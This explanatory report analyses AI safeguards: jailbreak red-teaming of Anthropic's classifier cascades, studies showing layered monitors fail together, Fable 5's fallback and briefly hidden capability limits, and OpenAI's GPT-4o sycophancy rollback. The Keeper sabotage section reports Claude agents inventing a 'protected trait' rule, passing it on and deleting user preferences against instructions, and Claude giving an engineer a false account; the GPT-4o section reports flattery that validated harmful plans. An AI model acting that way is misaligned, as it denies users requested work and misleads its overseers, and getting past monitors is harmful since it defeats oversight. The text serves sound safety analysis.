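Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the last system and found no universal jailbreak. It has the lowest rate of serious weaknesses, but the counts are too small to rank the newer designs. The red-teamers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the exchange classifier's rate, they would have found fewer than two, and at the 2025 design's rate, only about four.

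Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the first cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paper mentions this in a footnote and doesn't describe a similar attempt on the version with the probe.

The refusal rate of 0.05%, or one query in 2,000, comes from a month in which the filter ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on live traffic without acting on what it flagged. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the false-positive rate could be lower. Anthropic reports an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but that earlier figure was a rise in refusals over a small sample of conversations, while the 0.05% is a share of all queries. The rebuilt 2025 filters refused 0.073% of live queries, which makes the drop about a third, and the two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one. The improvement in running cost is much clearer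 than the improvement in refusals. Anthropic has since tuned the biology and cybersecurity filters on later models.

### When two filters miss the same attacks

Companies often justify several layers of safeguards by multiplying their failure rates. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and either one can block an attack, they should together miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. This is true only if their errors are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*:

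*both miss = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))*

For two filters that each miss 10%, the square root comes to 0.09.

| Correlation of errors | Calculation | Attacks that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 × 0.09 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0.01 + 1 × 0.09 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second filter still stops nearly half of what the first misses, but a company that assumed independence would expect it to stop nine-tenths.

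The miss rate is calculated differently for a cascade, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. If each stage misses 10% independently and both have to flag an attack, the cascade misses 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold for escalation. Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flags 0.05%, so the second stage clears about 109 of every 110 exchanges it receives.

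Sharma and colleagues examined how Claude's layers combine by replaying a sample of the prompts that red-teamers had written for the prototype. With refusal training alone, about 14% of these prompts produced a harmful answer. Adding the input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well cut it to 0.5%, so the output classifier caught three-quarters of the harmful answers that got past the other two layers. Judging whether the errors were independent would also require results for the output classifier without the input classifier.

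### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the assumption of independence directly in August 2026. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023:

- a filter for improbable wording
- a statistical check for odd fragments of text
- a guard model, which is a language model trained to classify requests and answers as safe or unsafe
- two linear probes, reading different depths of the model
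- a system prompt that encourages refusal
- a wrapper that scrambles several copies of the prompt and takes a vote on the answers

An automated attack then searched for wordings that would get each of 100 harmful requests past each safeguard. The researchers ran every search three times from different random starting points.

The attack succeeded 74% of the time against the unprotected model and 3% of the time against the guard model. The scrambling wrapper reduced the success rate to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no clear difference.

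Apart from the guard model, the safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. But two runs of the attack against the unprotected Vicuna model had a correlation of 0.62. Most of the shared failure therefore came from the requests, since the attack succeeds easily against Vicuna on some subjects and rarely on others. A company can't remove this correlation by choosing filters that work in different ways.

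The researchers also attacked the assembled layers and sent them 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones.

| Safeguards around Vicuna | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard model alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six together | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six layers to the guard model reduced the success rate of attacks by about one percentage point, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It also more than tripled refusals of harmless requests.

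Testing the layers separately underestimated both how many attacks would get through and how many harmless requests would be refused. Based on these tests, the six weaker safeguards should have let 47% of attacks through, but they let through 57%. All seven together should have refused 60% of the harmless requests, but they refused 83%, including 23 requests that no single layer had refused. Two of the layers change how the model produces its answer, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The full set also refused 398 of 400 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, which are designed to look suspicious.

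The guard model's effectiveness also depended on the attacker. When a language model rewrote its own prompts to get past the guard, 19% of its attacks succeeded, although this method used a thirtieth of the first attack's search budget.

These percentages don't apply to Claude. Vicuna is small, old and weakly trained to refuse, and several of the safeguards almost never triggered at the study's settings. The attack could also use Vicuna's internal word probabilities and test prompts directly against the safeguards, while a member of the public sees only Claude's replies. False alarms added up in the study because any one layer could block a request, whereas the second stage of Anthropic's cascade can reverse the first stage's decision.

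In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the combined safeguards let through more attacks than separate tests of each layer had predicted. When the test was repeated on Llama 2, a model that refuses far more readily, 6.3% of attacks got through instead of the predicted 1.3%. Anthropic's red-teamers avoided this error by attacking the complete system.

The study is also relevant to Anthropic's claim that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its answers. One of the probes on Vicuna caught 89% of the harmful requests in their plain form and none of the reworded ones. On Llama 2, a probe at the same depth caught 49% of the reworded requests. Reading internal activity isn't a protection in itself, although Anthropic's probe may well be more robust because it reads every layer of the model and continues to check while the answer appears.

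### Catching what the model would refuse anyway

A filter can score well on a test of harmful requests and still add little protection if the main model would have refused the requests the filter catches. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured how often this happens. He took 647 harmful requests from three public collections and had a language model write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all with the same aim. He then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google.

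Gemma answered 12 of the requests at least once when the wording was blunt, and 340 when it was indirect. 344 requests went unanswered in their blunt form but were answered in a softer one. Two automated graders agreed that Gemma gave a harmful answer to 297 of these, so the softer wording hadn't just turned them into milder questions.

Karne ran seven monitors on the same requests, each set to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. Four were guard models that read the text, and three read Gemma's internal activity. The first two columns of figures below are for the indirect wording. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a version that got past the monitor and that Gemma answered.

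| Monitor | Caught, of requests Gemma refused | Caught, of requests Gemma answered | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 153 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 270 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 261 |

Every monitor did worse on the requests that Gemma answered, which are the only ones where a monitor can prevent harm. Gemma itself refused about three-quarters of the requests that the linear probe caught, but only about half of those that gpt-oss-safeguard caught.

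Using two monitors together barely helped. When either monitor could flag a request, the best pair missed 108 of the 344 requests instead of 153, but it also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 when its threshold was loosened to allow the same false positive rate. When Karne held every combination to 1% false positives, no pair of this kind beat the best single monitor. All seven together missed 184, because each had to use a stricter threshold to stay within the limit. Fifteen of the 21 possible pairs missed the same requests more often than independent errors would predict, even though nobody was attacking the monitors.

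Karne proposes that the model and its monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. To test this, he computed the average difference in Qwen3Guard's internal activity between blunt and indirect versions of a request, then added that difference while the guard processed indirect requests. The text was unchanged, but the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Adding a difference computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%, so the guard was reacting largely to tone.

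Claude's filters might do better, because the monitors in the study judged only the request. The exchange classifier also reads the answer, which can be openly dangerous even when the question is polite. Karne's requests were also single English messages covering many kinds of harm, while Anthropic's filters specialise in a few weapons. His guard models are more like the general-purpose filters that developers can add to their own products.

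Anthropic's measure of jailbreak success also avoids the problem that Karne describes. It counts only attacks that end in a harmful answer, so a filter's score does not improve when it blocks something that Claude would have refused anyway. Rewording forbidden questions in innocent language still worked on the 2025 prototype. Sharma and colleagues list it as one of the two main strategies in the most successful jailbreak reports, although they doubt that the answers were as useful as their scores implied.

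Karne reduced the weakness by retraining Qwen3Guard on all three wordings of the harmful requests. The retrained guard caught 98% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, up from 24%, but it also flagged 16% of harmless requests with indirect wording, because that style appeared only in harmful training examples. Adding harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data reduced these false alarms to about 1%, and the guard still caught 89% of those harmful requests.

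The retrained guard flagged 9.4% of harmless questions containing a violent word, like those in XSTest, up from 0.4% for the original guard. A final version was also trained on harmless requests of this type, with a penalty for changes to the guard's scores on harmless text. It flagged 4.8% of these questions and caught 88% of the indirect requests.

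## Fallback to a weaker model in Claude Fable 5

A false positive does less damage if the user still gets a useful answer. Anthropic relied on this when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model's filters covered far more subjects than the weapons filters on earlier versions of Claude, and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests.

Fable 5 belongs to a tier of models that Anthropic calls Mythos-class and ranks above its Opus models. In April, Anthropic limited the first Mythos-class model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations that defend important software, through its Project Glasswing programme. Axios's *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the public version came less than three months after Anthropic judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

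### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the general public. At launch, only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, which lacks the cybersecurity filters. In its launch post, Anthropic listed three areas in which classifiers pass a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8:

- cybersecurity, including exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and other steps of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it
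- biology and chemistry, where most requests fall back, even harmless ones
- distillation, which means collecting Claude's answers on a large scale to train a competing model

The product tells the user whenever Opus takes over. Developers who build their own software on Claude can have Fable refuse flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

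Anthropic said it extended its biology filters beyond weapons because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and because its models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

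Fallback gives users less capable help rather than none. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Fable scores about as well as Opus 4.8 on tasks that trigger Fable's classifiers. The protection therefore depends on how much harm someone could do with Opus 4.8 and on that model's own safeguards.

The loss to the user can be small. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi notes that Fable's classifiers blocked the tasks in ProgramBench, a programming test. Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93% on the test and Opus 4.8 between 79% and 88%, so falling back to Opus 4.8 would lower the score by about five percentage points. Biologists probably lose more, because the classifiers cover most of what they ask.

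### Verified professionals and stored conversations

Security researchers and biologists often need the help that Fable withholds. At launch, Anthropic planned to let cybersecurity organisations apply for Mythos 5. It also planned to give selected biologists a version with the cybersecurity filters but without the biology and chemistry filters. By September, a Life Sciences Verification Program offered vetted people and organisations looser biology safeguards. A Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work.

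Some companies can benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* describes Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and tracks whether they are fixed. Any company on the Claude Enterprise plan can use it without joining the verification programme. The company gets a list of flaws, and Anthropic controls how the model looks for them.

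At launch, Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and from people who use the models through another company's cloud. The records help it find attacks spread across many requests and harmless requests that the filters flagged by mistake. Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

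Customers with strict confidentiality requirements had reason to object to the retention rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns businesses that safety monitoring and possible government access to their data had become closely related questions. By November, Anthropic had softened the rule. Its product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists 30 days of retention as the default and offers an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which runs automated monitoring on records that stay in the customer's own systems. Only a few customers had it in November, in a private test. Until it is widely available, eligible customers can use Fable with no retention, so the retained records no longer cover all traffic.

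### Attempts to break the filters

Anthropic first tested whether the filters recognised undisguised attacks. With fallback switched off, Fable made no progress on the company's cybersecurity tests.

The company then paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks, and they found no universal one in more than 1,000 hours of work. An unnamed partner sent Fable single harmful requests about cyberattacks, some using one of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable complied with none of them. Single messages that use known techniques are a fairly easy test, however, because a developer can train its filters on them.

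The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable in what Anthropic called "a brief initial testing window". The institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its work on GPT-5.6, so it might well have completed one for Fable with more time. Anthropic thinks a perfect defence is probably impossible, and aims to make jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

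In another of the company's tests, an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could go back and try again each time the filters blocked it. Fable resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, such as encrypting files on a remote server, so the results are weak evidence of how well the filters would work in a long, realistic attack. Anthropic is also the source for the outside results, including the institute's.

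### What "under 5% of sessions" counts

Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. The remaining sessions, under 5%, include fallbacks triggered by every kind of flag, correct or not, so this share is not a false-positive rate.

Suppose each request has the same small chance *q* of triggering a fallback, independently of the others. In a session of *n* requests, the chance of at least one fallback is:

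*1 − (1 − q)ⁿ*

The table uses an invented value of 0.25% for *q*.

| Requests in the session | Chance of at least one fallback |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 39% |

The same filter would therefore be barely noticeable in short chats but troublesome in long programming jobs. Real requests aren't independent, because a person who asks one biology question tends to ask more. This concentrates the fallbacks in fewer sessions and people. For example, a historian may never see a fallback, while a biology student may get one on most requests.

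The figure also does not separate mistaken blocks from intended ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides cybersecurity requests into several groups. Some are clearly harmful, such as building a chain of exploits, and others are dual-use, such as finding vulnerabilities. The filters should block both. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

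The margin gives some protection against jailbreaks. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter may reach only the harmless requests in the margin, and would need a better method to reach the harmful ones. But the margin also causes fallbacks on users' ordinary work. A vaccine researcher's question about a virus is different because Anthropic intends to block such questions, even if they are legitimate, and so wouldn't count the fallback as an error.

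### The hidden safeguards

A fourth category, requests about developing the most advanced language models, had no notice and no fallback. Fable would still answer these requests, but with deliberately reduced effectiveness. Examples included software for the first stage of training, systems that spread training over many machines, and the design of AI chips. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) points out that the launch post left this category out, but the original system card described it.

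thezvi quotes the withdrawn passage, which names three possible methods. Anthropic could change the prompt before the model read it. It could use a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, much as Karne did with Qwen3Guard. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which alters the model's behaviour by training a small number of its weights.

Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The affected share of those organisations' own traffic would be higher. If they sent an average amount of traffic, it would be at least 30% (0.03 / 0.1). Large AI developers probably send much more than the average, which would make the share smaller.

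The company's reason was that recent models could speed up AI development. It feared helping other developers build systems as risky as its own without equally strong safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the danger was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

The criticism was immediate. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the passage at length and objected to a model that silently corrupts its answers to slow down research its maker dislikes. Dean Ball, an AI researcher and policy analyst, called the approach "shockingly hostile". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* described the visible filters as sensitive and frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and objected mainly to the hidden ones.

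Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect raised a more practical problem in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. A secretly weakened model could have hindered outside firms that test models for safety and reliability, and developers wouldn't have known whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules.

Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the change on 10 June, and Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests about AI development now fall back to an Opus model, with a notice. The Batch still objected to the restriction, comparing it to a hypothetical Microsoft ban on developers building competing applications on Windows.

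Visible safeguards also have a drawback, because the notices let an attacker see which attempts failed. Suppose a filter catches 90% of an attacker's rewordings, and each attempt is independent. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one got through is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the attacker knows which one. To reduce that chance to 20%, the filter would have to catch about 98.9% of the rewordings. With the same classifier, that requires a lower threshold, which produces more false positives. If the safeguard is hidden, the attacker gets 20 fluent answers and has to work out which are good.

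There is a real argument for hiding a safeguard from users, but doing so also hides its mistakes. A researcher whose harmless request triggers a hidden safeguard sees only a poor answer and can't report the error, so the developer has less information for improving the filter. The researcher may also rely on the poor answer in later work. If the fallback is visible, the researcher can rephrase the question, apply for verified access or use another product.

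### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to deny access to foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

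Moussouris, an outside expert who said that Anthropic wasn't paying her, took a similar view. In a passage that Willison quotes, she described the episode to The Atlantic as "the model working as intended" for defensive work. But the filters had failed to stop something that Anthropic meant them to block. The company says the researchers had reached the borderline area around the truly harmful requests, but not those requests themselves.

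The episode also shows that fallback protects only against abilities that the weaker model lacks. If Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws, a flagged user might have received the same help from Opus, unless its own safeguards prevented it.

On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier. According to Anthropic, this classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't measure protection against other techniques. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic didn't say how many more.

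Anthropic wrote that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Poireault (2026) repeats this judgement in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, relying on Anthropic's account.

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

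1. how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist
2. how many different kinds of attack it works for
3. how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
4. how easily other people could find or obtain it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same work. A shared scale might have given Anthropic and the government a way to discuss this before the suspension.

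### Loosening the filters

Over the summer, users reported that Fable was passing harmless requests to the weaker model and that some sessions were stopping mid-task. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports one user's joke that the model still refused to explain how babies are made. Another user, who had been pleased with the many bugs Fable found in a 200,000-line project, was surprised at how jarring and "kind of offensive" a rejected question felt.

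Anthropic had expected complaints. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology blocked because the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months. After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier.

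In Anthropic's tests, the new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. The figure combines results across its products, so the effect in any one product could be larger or smaller. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now usually reach Fable, and doctors and nurses get more help with clinical tasks. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecule design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

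The boundary is hard to place because medicine uses dangerous materials. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic checked that the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no detection rate. The 85% figure measures how much more the filter lets through, but it doesn't show how many of those additional requests are dangerous.

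Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it wrongly flags fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 did at its June launch, though its safeguards still trigger more readily than those of Opus 5. The comparison doesn't cover the version of Fable 5 that returned in July with a stricter classifier. Fable 5.1 also lets all users search source code for vulnerabilities. A report in which Fable 5 did this, among other things, had prompted the US government's export controls in June.

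The remaining filters still measurably reduced coding performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. TechSpot cautions that these are Anthropic's own results.

In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and reported about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on its chat, coding and office products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If these two areas account for nearly all blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned cybersecurity, since 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. The company says the safeguards are as robust as before. According to thezvi, Fable 5.2's cybersecurity safeguards resemble those of Opus 5.5. The model still blocks attempts to break into systems, exploit writing and most biology research.

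These figures all describe the same family of filters, but each counts something different.

| Date | What Anthropic counted | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Sessions with at least one fallback | All sessions | Under 5% |
| 30 June | Uses of the technique in Amazon's report | All uses of that technique | Over 99% blocked |
| 7 August | Biology fallbacks | Fable 5 before the update | About 85% fewer |
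| 1 September | Cybersecurity requests flagged by mistake | Fable 5 at launch | Fewer, by an unstated amount |
| November | Blocks of all kinds | Fable 5.1 | About 55% fewer |

It would be wrong to multiply the August and November figures, which for biology would give 9% of fallbacks remaining (15% after August, and 60% of those after November). The August test compared two filters on one model, while the November test compared two models in early use. The people who used the two models may have asked different questions, and some biologists had probably stopped asking Fable altogether.

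The block rates also come only from Anthropic's own measurements. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and the firm Frontier Design tested the model underlying Fable 5.2 before its release. Those tests can measure the model's abilities and behavior, but not how often the finished product blocks a customer's harmless question.

### Accusations of sabotage

The dispute over hidden safeguards returned in late November, when several developers accused Claude of quietly spoiling their work, especially on machine learning. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two of the best-known cases.

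The first came from a pixel artist who calls himself Astropulse and trains image models. A model that Claude helped him build still produced broken pictures after 24,000 training steps, while one built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon produced clean ones after 4,000. He accused Claude of ignoring his instructions and building something different from what it had described. His comparison covers only one project per assistant, so an ordinary programming error could explain the difference. Image models for pixel art also fall outside the category that Anthropic's safeguards for AI development target.

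The second case came from Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper. He asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged the company's code, and Neon reported that it had. Kozloski then published a timeline that an engineer had assembled from Claude's work logs and the company's messages. In October, a manager told Claude to keep all the members' preferences about looks unless they made the matching less accurate. Claude agreed. Within two hours, its helper agents had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and excluded it, along with skin tone. Claude later told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay, but another agent deleted them.

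By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code discarded a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so someone who asked for "light skin and blue eyes" also lost the preference for blue eyes. It also discarded features that the matching model didn't track, such as freckles. The record of the code change lists Opus 5.5, not Fable, as co-author, so the case has no clear link to Fable's filters.

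Edwin Arbus, who handles communication with Anthropic's users, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. He blamed "overcaution", saying that during long tasks Claude makes up rules for itself and keeps following them after they have stopped being useful. According to Infobae, Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work. Arbus advised users to have Claude review the rules it had set and drop the unnecessary ones, and he asked for session identifiers so the company could examine individual cases.

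Overcaution fits the Keeper timeline fairly well, because agents passed along a rule that no person had requested, but it doesn't explain why Claude told the engineer something that turned out to be false. The damage to Keeper was the same whether or not anyone intended it.

Arbus acknowledged that Anthropic had secretly weakened answers during Fable 5's first two days. He said it no longer does so and that some of the November criticism relied on an outdated system card. Fable 5.2 has a different kind of limit on AI research. During training, Anthropic held the model to roughly Opus 5.5's level in skills such as speeding up the code that runs on AI chips. The company disclosed this and says that related skills, including general programming, didn't suffer. Users see no notice when they reach this limit, because it doesn't trigger a filter or a switch to another model.

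Drew Breunig, founder of Cmpnd, criticised both sides. Punto Informatico's *Claude sabota il lavoro degli utenti?* recounts his argument that questioning a model about its motives proves nothing, because after a long and disappointing session it will almost always apologise, even for a correct decision. He also thought that Anthropic had lost credibility with people working at the leading edge of AI development. Kozloski's request to Neon has a similar weakness to the questioning Breunig described, because it suggested the answer. His logs are better evidence than Neon's verdict, although Neon wrote the summary and Keeper chose which records to publish.

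Neither side has published a controlled comparison. One way to test the accusation would be to give Claude and a rival the same machine-learning task many times, along with equally difficult programming tasks unrelated to AI, and have reviewers grade the results without knowing which model produced them. If Claude fell behind only on the machine-learning tasks, that would suggest a limit specific to machine learning, though it could be the one Anthropic has already disclosed.

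## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Before AI companies release an update, they test it on their own customers by giving some people the new version, leaving the rest on the old one, and seeing which group is happier. In April 2025, a test like this favoured an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI released the update but withdrew it within days because it flattered people too heavily.

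### What each stage of a release can detect

A staged release begins inside the company. Developers run automated tests on the new version, attack it, and ask staff to talk to it. These checks are easy to repeat and put no customer at risk, but automated tests find only the faults that someone thought to test for. Staff who chat with the model may notice other faults, but they can't tell how common those faults are, and they don't use the product the way millions of customers do.

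Next, a small share of users get the new version, often in an A/B test. Software assigns people at random to the old version (A) or the new one (B), and the company compares the two groups' ratings and habits. Suppose users approve of 70% of 10,000 rated answers from A and 72% of 10,000 from B. The standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is:

*√((0.70 × 0.30 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 10,000) = 0.0064, or 0.64 percentage points*

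A gap of two points is about three times as large, so it probably isn't luck. But the test shows only that people approve of B more often. It can't detect harms that the company doesn't record or that take months to develop.

Small trials also miss rare faults. If a fault affects one conversation in 100,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including at least one case. A million conversations would contain about ten. Wider release therefore reveals rare faults, but it also exposes more people to them.

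The last stage is rollback, in which the company restores the previous version. This limits how long a fault lasts but can't undo what people did on the faulty version's advice.

### Six days in April

OpenAI gave two accounts of the episode. The longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that tried to please users not only with compliments but also by validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. In one widely shared exchange, ChatGPT told a user that a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius.

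The company's dates give the following sequence:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update.
- **Friday 25 April:** The release was complete.
- **Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April:** Staff monitored early use and feedback. By Sunday they had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should, and late that night they changed the system prompt to restrain it.
- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours, because the company wanted to keep the service stable.
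- **Tuesday 29 April:** OpenAI published its first account.

OpenAI says the change to the system prompt removed much of the harm, but the company still considered a full rollback necessary.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, and OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The post also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published anything. The commentary *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* was harsher and said the post contained little that outsiders didn't already know.

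OpenAI's second account, published on 2 May, is far more useful because it includes a decision that reflects badly on the company. OpenAI launched the model even though some expert testers had felt that it was slightly off.

### The tests that looked good

The update had gone through most of the stages described above before the launch. The automated tests, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. The small group who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it.

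Before each launch, OpenAI has people who know its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, spend time with the new version in sessions it calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers were worried about the change in tone and style, but none explicitly named flattery as the problem. OpenAI gave more weight to two sets of favourable numbers than to the testers' vaguer concerns, and launched the update.

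The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. But OpenAI didn't require new versions to pass a test for sycophancy. Its research on emotional reliance hadn't become part of the launch process either. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests of false statements and deception mainly to track progress.

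OpenAI was reasonably reluctant to cancel the update, since a company can't cancel every update that a few testers dislike. But staff could have written a short test for the suspected fault. For example, they could have asked the model to assess the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. A large gap between the two assessments would have given OpenAI measurable evidence of the fault within a few days.

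### Why users preferred the worse version

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. One added a reinforcement learning reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The company thinks the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

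A simplified calculation shows how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings score the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. Training favours the answer with the higher weighted average of the two scores. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its real weights.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
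|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.74 |

If three changes each move 20 points of weight towards approval, the candid answer still ranks first after any one of them, but the flattering answer ranks first after all three. Testing each change separately would therefore miss the fault, and only a test of the combined model could reveal it.

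OpenAI tested the combined model, but the A/B test had the same weakness as the training. Suppose that in 5% of conversations the user describes a plan that would hurt them. Users approve of 70% of the old version's ordinary answers and 40% of its candid warnings about such plans. They approve of 72% of the new version's ordinary answers and 80% of its answers that praise such plans.

- Old version: 95% × 70% + 5% × 40% = 68.5% approval
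- New version: 95% × 72% + 5% × 80% = 72.4% approval

The new version scores 3.9 points higher, and just over half of that gain comes from encouraging people to harm themselves or their interests. Thumbs-up ratings were both a training target and one of the metrics in the A/B test, so the test partly measured whether the training had achieved its own goal.

Users also rate answers too early, after reading them but before acting on them. OpenAI acknowledged that it hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone may enjoy one compliment but grow suspicious after thirty. This could be part of the reason the problem became clear in a weekend of general use but not in the trial.

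User feedback still has value. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and feedback helped OpenAI recognise the problem by Sunday. The company's explanation of the cause is only an "early assessment". Neither account gives the size of the A/B test, its results or a measurement of how much flattery increased, so outsiders can't check how much each change contributed.

### What OpenAI changed

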